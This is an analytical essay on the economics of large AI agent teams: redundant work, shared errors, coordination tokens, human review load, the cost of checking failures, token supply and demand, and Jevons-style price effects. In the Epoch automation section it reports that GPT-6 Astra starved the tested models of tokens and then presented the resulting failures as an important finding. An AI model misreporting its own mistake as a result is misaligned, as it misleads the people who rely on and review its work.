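Repeated work uses up compute. If there are 20 promising ways to speed up a program and each AI picks one at random, ten AIs will try about 8 different ideas on average and 100 AIs will try nearly all 20, so ten times as many AIs test only about 2.5 times as many ideas. Copies of one model may test even fewer, because they have the same weights and tend to pick the same ideas. A shared record of earlier attempts helps, and AlphaEvolve got worse results when its developers removed its record.

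Copies can also share errors. If a model has a 20% chance of solving any problem, and each try is independent, ten tries solve 89% of problems:

1 − (1 − 0.2)¹⁰ = 0.89

But suppose the model solves 40% of the problems half the time and never solves the rest. A single try still solves 20% on average, but ten tries solve only about 40%, because every copy fails on the same 60% of problems. A vote among the copies wouldn't help with those problems either.

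Coordination takes tokens as well. Ten agents that all exchange messages form 45 pairs, and 1,000 agents form nearly 500,000. Having a lead agent hand out the work avoids most of these messages, but the lead agent has to read the results. If 1,000 subagents each send back a 1,000-token report, the reports fill the million-token context that Epoch AI gives as the maximum for Claude Opus 4.7. Intermediate agents could summarise the reports, but this would use more tokens and lose some detail.

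### Large teams of agents

Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* relays Anthropic's account of an engineer who asked Claude Fable 5.2 to build a prototype operating system from an empty folder. The model coordinated more than 1,000 subagents, which wrote, tested and reviewed code around the clock for eight days. The finished system boots on a laptop and has its own drivers, file storage, windows and installer.

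If 1,000 subagents each wrote 35 tokens per second the whole time, they produced about 24 billion tokens. At Fable 5.2's price of $40 per million output tokens, those tokens would cost a customer nearly $1 million. At GPT-5's rate on METR's tasks, they would equal 3,000 to 30,000 days of human work. These figures are rough because the subagents may have spent much of the time waiting. There is also no result for a team of 100 or for a single agent, so it is impossible to tell how much the last 900 subagents contributed.

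A newsletter, *Anthropic ships Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that Anthropic found teams of Mythos agents wrote large programs three times as fast as one agent. The newsletter doesn't give the size of the teams. If each had ten agents, a team would finish three programs in the time that ten agents working separately would take to finish ten. A team would then be worth using for someone who needs one program soon, but a company with many programs to write would get more from the same chips by giving each agent its own program.

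### Human review

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double engineers' output within a year, measured by the number of pull requests they merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged.

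Developers submitted an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. The median size of a change also rose from 35 lines to 61. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use it, relative to coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed in the same months. Their main estimate is that using AI increased output about 1.5-fold.

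Token use grew much faster than output. Between July 2025 and April 2026, monthly spending on the coding agent Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold. These figures leave out the cost of Cursor, the tool developers were switching from, so total AI spending must have risen less steeply. Even so, the company bought far more AI work for each change it merged.

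The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The load on each reviewer doubled, and review changed:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Multiplying the shares by the growth in volume shows that the number of pull requests that got a written human comment rose about 1.7-fold. Careful review therefore grew roughly in line with the number of reviewers. The company handled the other pull requests with automated review and approvals without comment.

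There was no visible drop in code quality. The share of changes that developers reversed didn't rise, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. These measures would miss faults that take longer to appear. The company was also well placed to benefit from AI, with no limit on token spending and a lot of new code. AI raised output by 44% in code collections started since 2022. The gain in older ones was 12%, which was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

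*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found a similar pattern in public code from 224 organisations that work on AI. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. For developers who run fleets of agents, the share was below 30%. But these developers' share was already only about 50% in early 2024, before such agents were in use, so AI explains only part of the gap.

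More code doesn't bring a proportional increase in finished products. Demirer, Musolff and Yang reported in September 2026 that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180%, but software releases by only 30%. By Amdahl's law, this would happen if coding had been about 36% of the work behind a release and the rest took as long as before. Coding's real share could be larger, since 180% is the highest of their figures and a smaller increase would imply a larger share.

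### Charging for failures and checks

In October 2026, Epoch AI tested whether six leading models could do its employees' work. It gave them 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments. Each model received about the same background information as a new employee and had one try at each task, with no human help (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*).

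*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra did best, each meeting 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch AI would still have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for changes. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. A reviewer would have to examine the experiment's set-up to notice the mistake.

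In November Epoch AI tested Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models on its own work, and none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* AIs can still do some of Epoch AI's work. In the October round, Hong and colleagues removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that job.

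A count of human-equivalent workers should include the cost of failures. Suppose AIs attempt A tasks a day, each of which would take a person a day. A share p of the results is good enough to use, and a person needs a fraction h of a day to check each one. If the checker throws away the failures,

net workers = A × (p − h)

The table gives the result for 1,000 attempts a day, assuming an eight-hour working day.

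| Share of attempts that succeed | 10-minute check | 1-hour check | 2-hour check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 879 | 775 | 650 |
| 50% | 479 | 375 | 250 |
| 20% | 179 | 75 | −50 |

In the last case, people would save time by doing the successful tasks themselves. The formula holds only if checkers catch every failure. Any errors they miss carry over into later work. A project with 20 steps that all have to be right succeeds 36% of the time if each step is 95% reliable, and 82% of the time if each is 99% reliable.

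The number of people available to check results can also limit how much work AIs get done. If OpenAI's estimated 7 million AI workers each completed a day's work and each result took a person an hour to check, the company would need 875,000 full-time checkers. The roughly 10,000 employees of the leading AI companies could check only 80,000 results a day. A larger AI workforce would have to do work that a computer can check, such as writing kernels, or work that nobody checks closely.

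Anthropic's experience suggests that the nominal counts overstate how much work gets done. By the earlier estimate, the agents on its main internal platform write enough tokens to match at least the combined staff of the leading AI companies. Yet according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi's newsletter review of the models' safety report, METR estimates that AI makes research at Anthropic only about 1.9 times as fast, or possibly up to 3 times. Unreliable work and human supervision probably explain part of the difference, though research also depends on compute for experiments.

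### Where efficiency gains go

A developer can use an efficiency gain to run a larger model, let it reason for longer or give it a longer history to work from, instead of running more AIs. Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis gives an idea of how much of such a gain longer histories can use up. It estimated how many tokens the world's 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 chips could generate if they all ran Kimi K2.6, with at least 35 tokens per second for each user and 1,000 output tokens per request.

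| Input tokens per request | Output tokens per second worldwide |
|---|---|
| 8,000 | 20 billion |
| 25,000 | 6 billion |
| 128,000 | 500 million |

Going from the shortest input to the longest cuts output 40-fold. Software gains at the 3.2-fold yearly rate estimated earlier would take just over three years to make up for this. The loss is probably smaller in practice, because Epoch AI treated every request as a single turn and so left out the computation an agent saves by reusing its cached history.

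Epoch AI expects the supply of tokens to grow 3.4-fold a year for a fixed model and input length. Demand appears to be growing faster. Google's services were processing 1.2 billion tokens per second, and Exponential View, a research and newsletter company, estimated about 5 billion for all providers. Both totals had been growing around 10-fold a year. They probably include input tokens, so they aren't directly comparable with the figures in the table.

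Epoch AI also estimated demand from software engineers. Meta reportedly uses roughly 1 million output tokens per employee per day, and some Apple engineers could reportedly spend up to $300 a day, enough for 25 million output tokens from Kimi K2.6. The world has about 30 million software engineers, and 47% of developers in a 2025 survey used AI daily. If that share of engineers used tokens at these rates, they would need 200 million to 4 billion output tokens per second. That ranges from 1% of the supply if inputs are short to eight times the supply if they are long.

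The 10-fold figure counts only the tokens that providers processed, and they can't process more than their chips allow. Some of the growth must therefore have come from efficiency gains or spare capacity. A 3.4-fold growth in supply and a 3.2-fold software gain would together allow about 11-fold growth, so they could have kept up with demand so far. Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't know what mix of small and large models produced the tokens, and that price changes also affected demand.

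It predicted that a shortage would raise the price of tokens from large models and that everyday users would move to smaller ones. Anthropic had already reduced customers' quotas at busy times. But not every later release fits the prediction, since Anthropic priced Fable 5.2 lower than its predecessor.

Lower prices can themselves raise demand. In 1865 the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power had more uses. Whether this happens depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which measures how strongly buyers respond to a change in price. If efficiency rises k-fold and prices fall by the same factor,

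compute demanded = k^(ε − 1) × the original amount

Greater efficiency raises compute use if ε is above 1. If ε is 1.5 and efficiency doubles, buyers want 2.8 times as many tokens, which takes 1.4 times as much compute.

When the number of chips is fixed, they still produce twice as many tokens, so the Jevons effect can't cancel the efficiency gain. With ε at 1.5, though, competition among buyers would limit the fall in the token price to 37%, and each chip would earn 26% more. Moving chips from paying customers to AI researchers would therefore cost a company more revenue, which affects who gets the tokens.

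Spending so far suggests strong demand. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI, although the cost of running a model of a given ability fell throughout this period. This doesn't prove that ε is above 1, because the models also became more capable, which would have raised demand at any price.

### Why AIs may lose less than people

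Large groups of AIs have some advantages over large groups of people. If one agent discovers that a compiler setting causes a fault, it can add a line to a set of notes that every other agent loads at the start of its next session. Prefix reuse means that reading the notes takes little compute. A company can't pass on a lesson to 1,000 employees so easily. A wrong note would spread just as fast, though, and agents that share notes may be more likely to have the same ideas. Operators can counter this by giving agents different instructions or using several different models.

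AIs also work day and night, which helps a project finish sooner, but the estimates of human-equivalent workers already include this gain.

The most important advantage of having more AIs may be that an operator can choose where to use them. A company with 1,000 engineers has to find work for all of them every day, but an operator can put 1,000 agents on a job for an hour, then move the compute to something else when the job no longer splits well among that many agents.

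Some of the losses could also shrink as people learn to work with AI. A study by He and colleagues found that developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. The researchers caution that more productive developers may use AI more, and they couldn't separate the effect of experience from that of better models.

How much these advantages matter depends on the work. Meta has thousands of kernel variants to tune, mostly as separate jobs that a computer can score, so ten times as many agents could tune nearly ten times as many variants. Designing a new model divides into fewer separate jobs, and the agents working on it would have to share the same limited compute for experiments.
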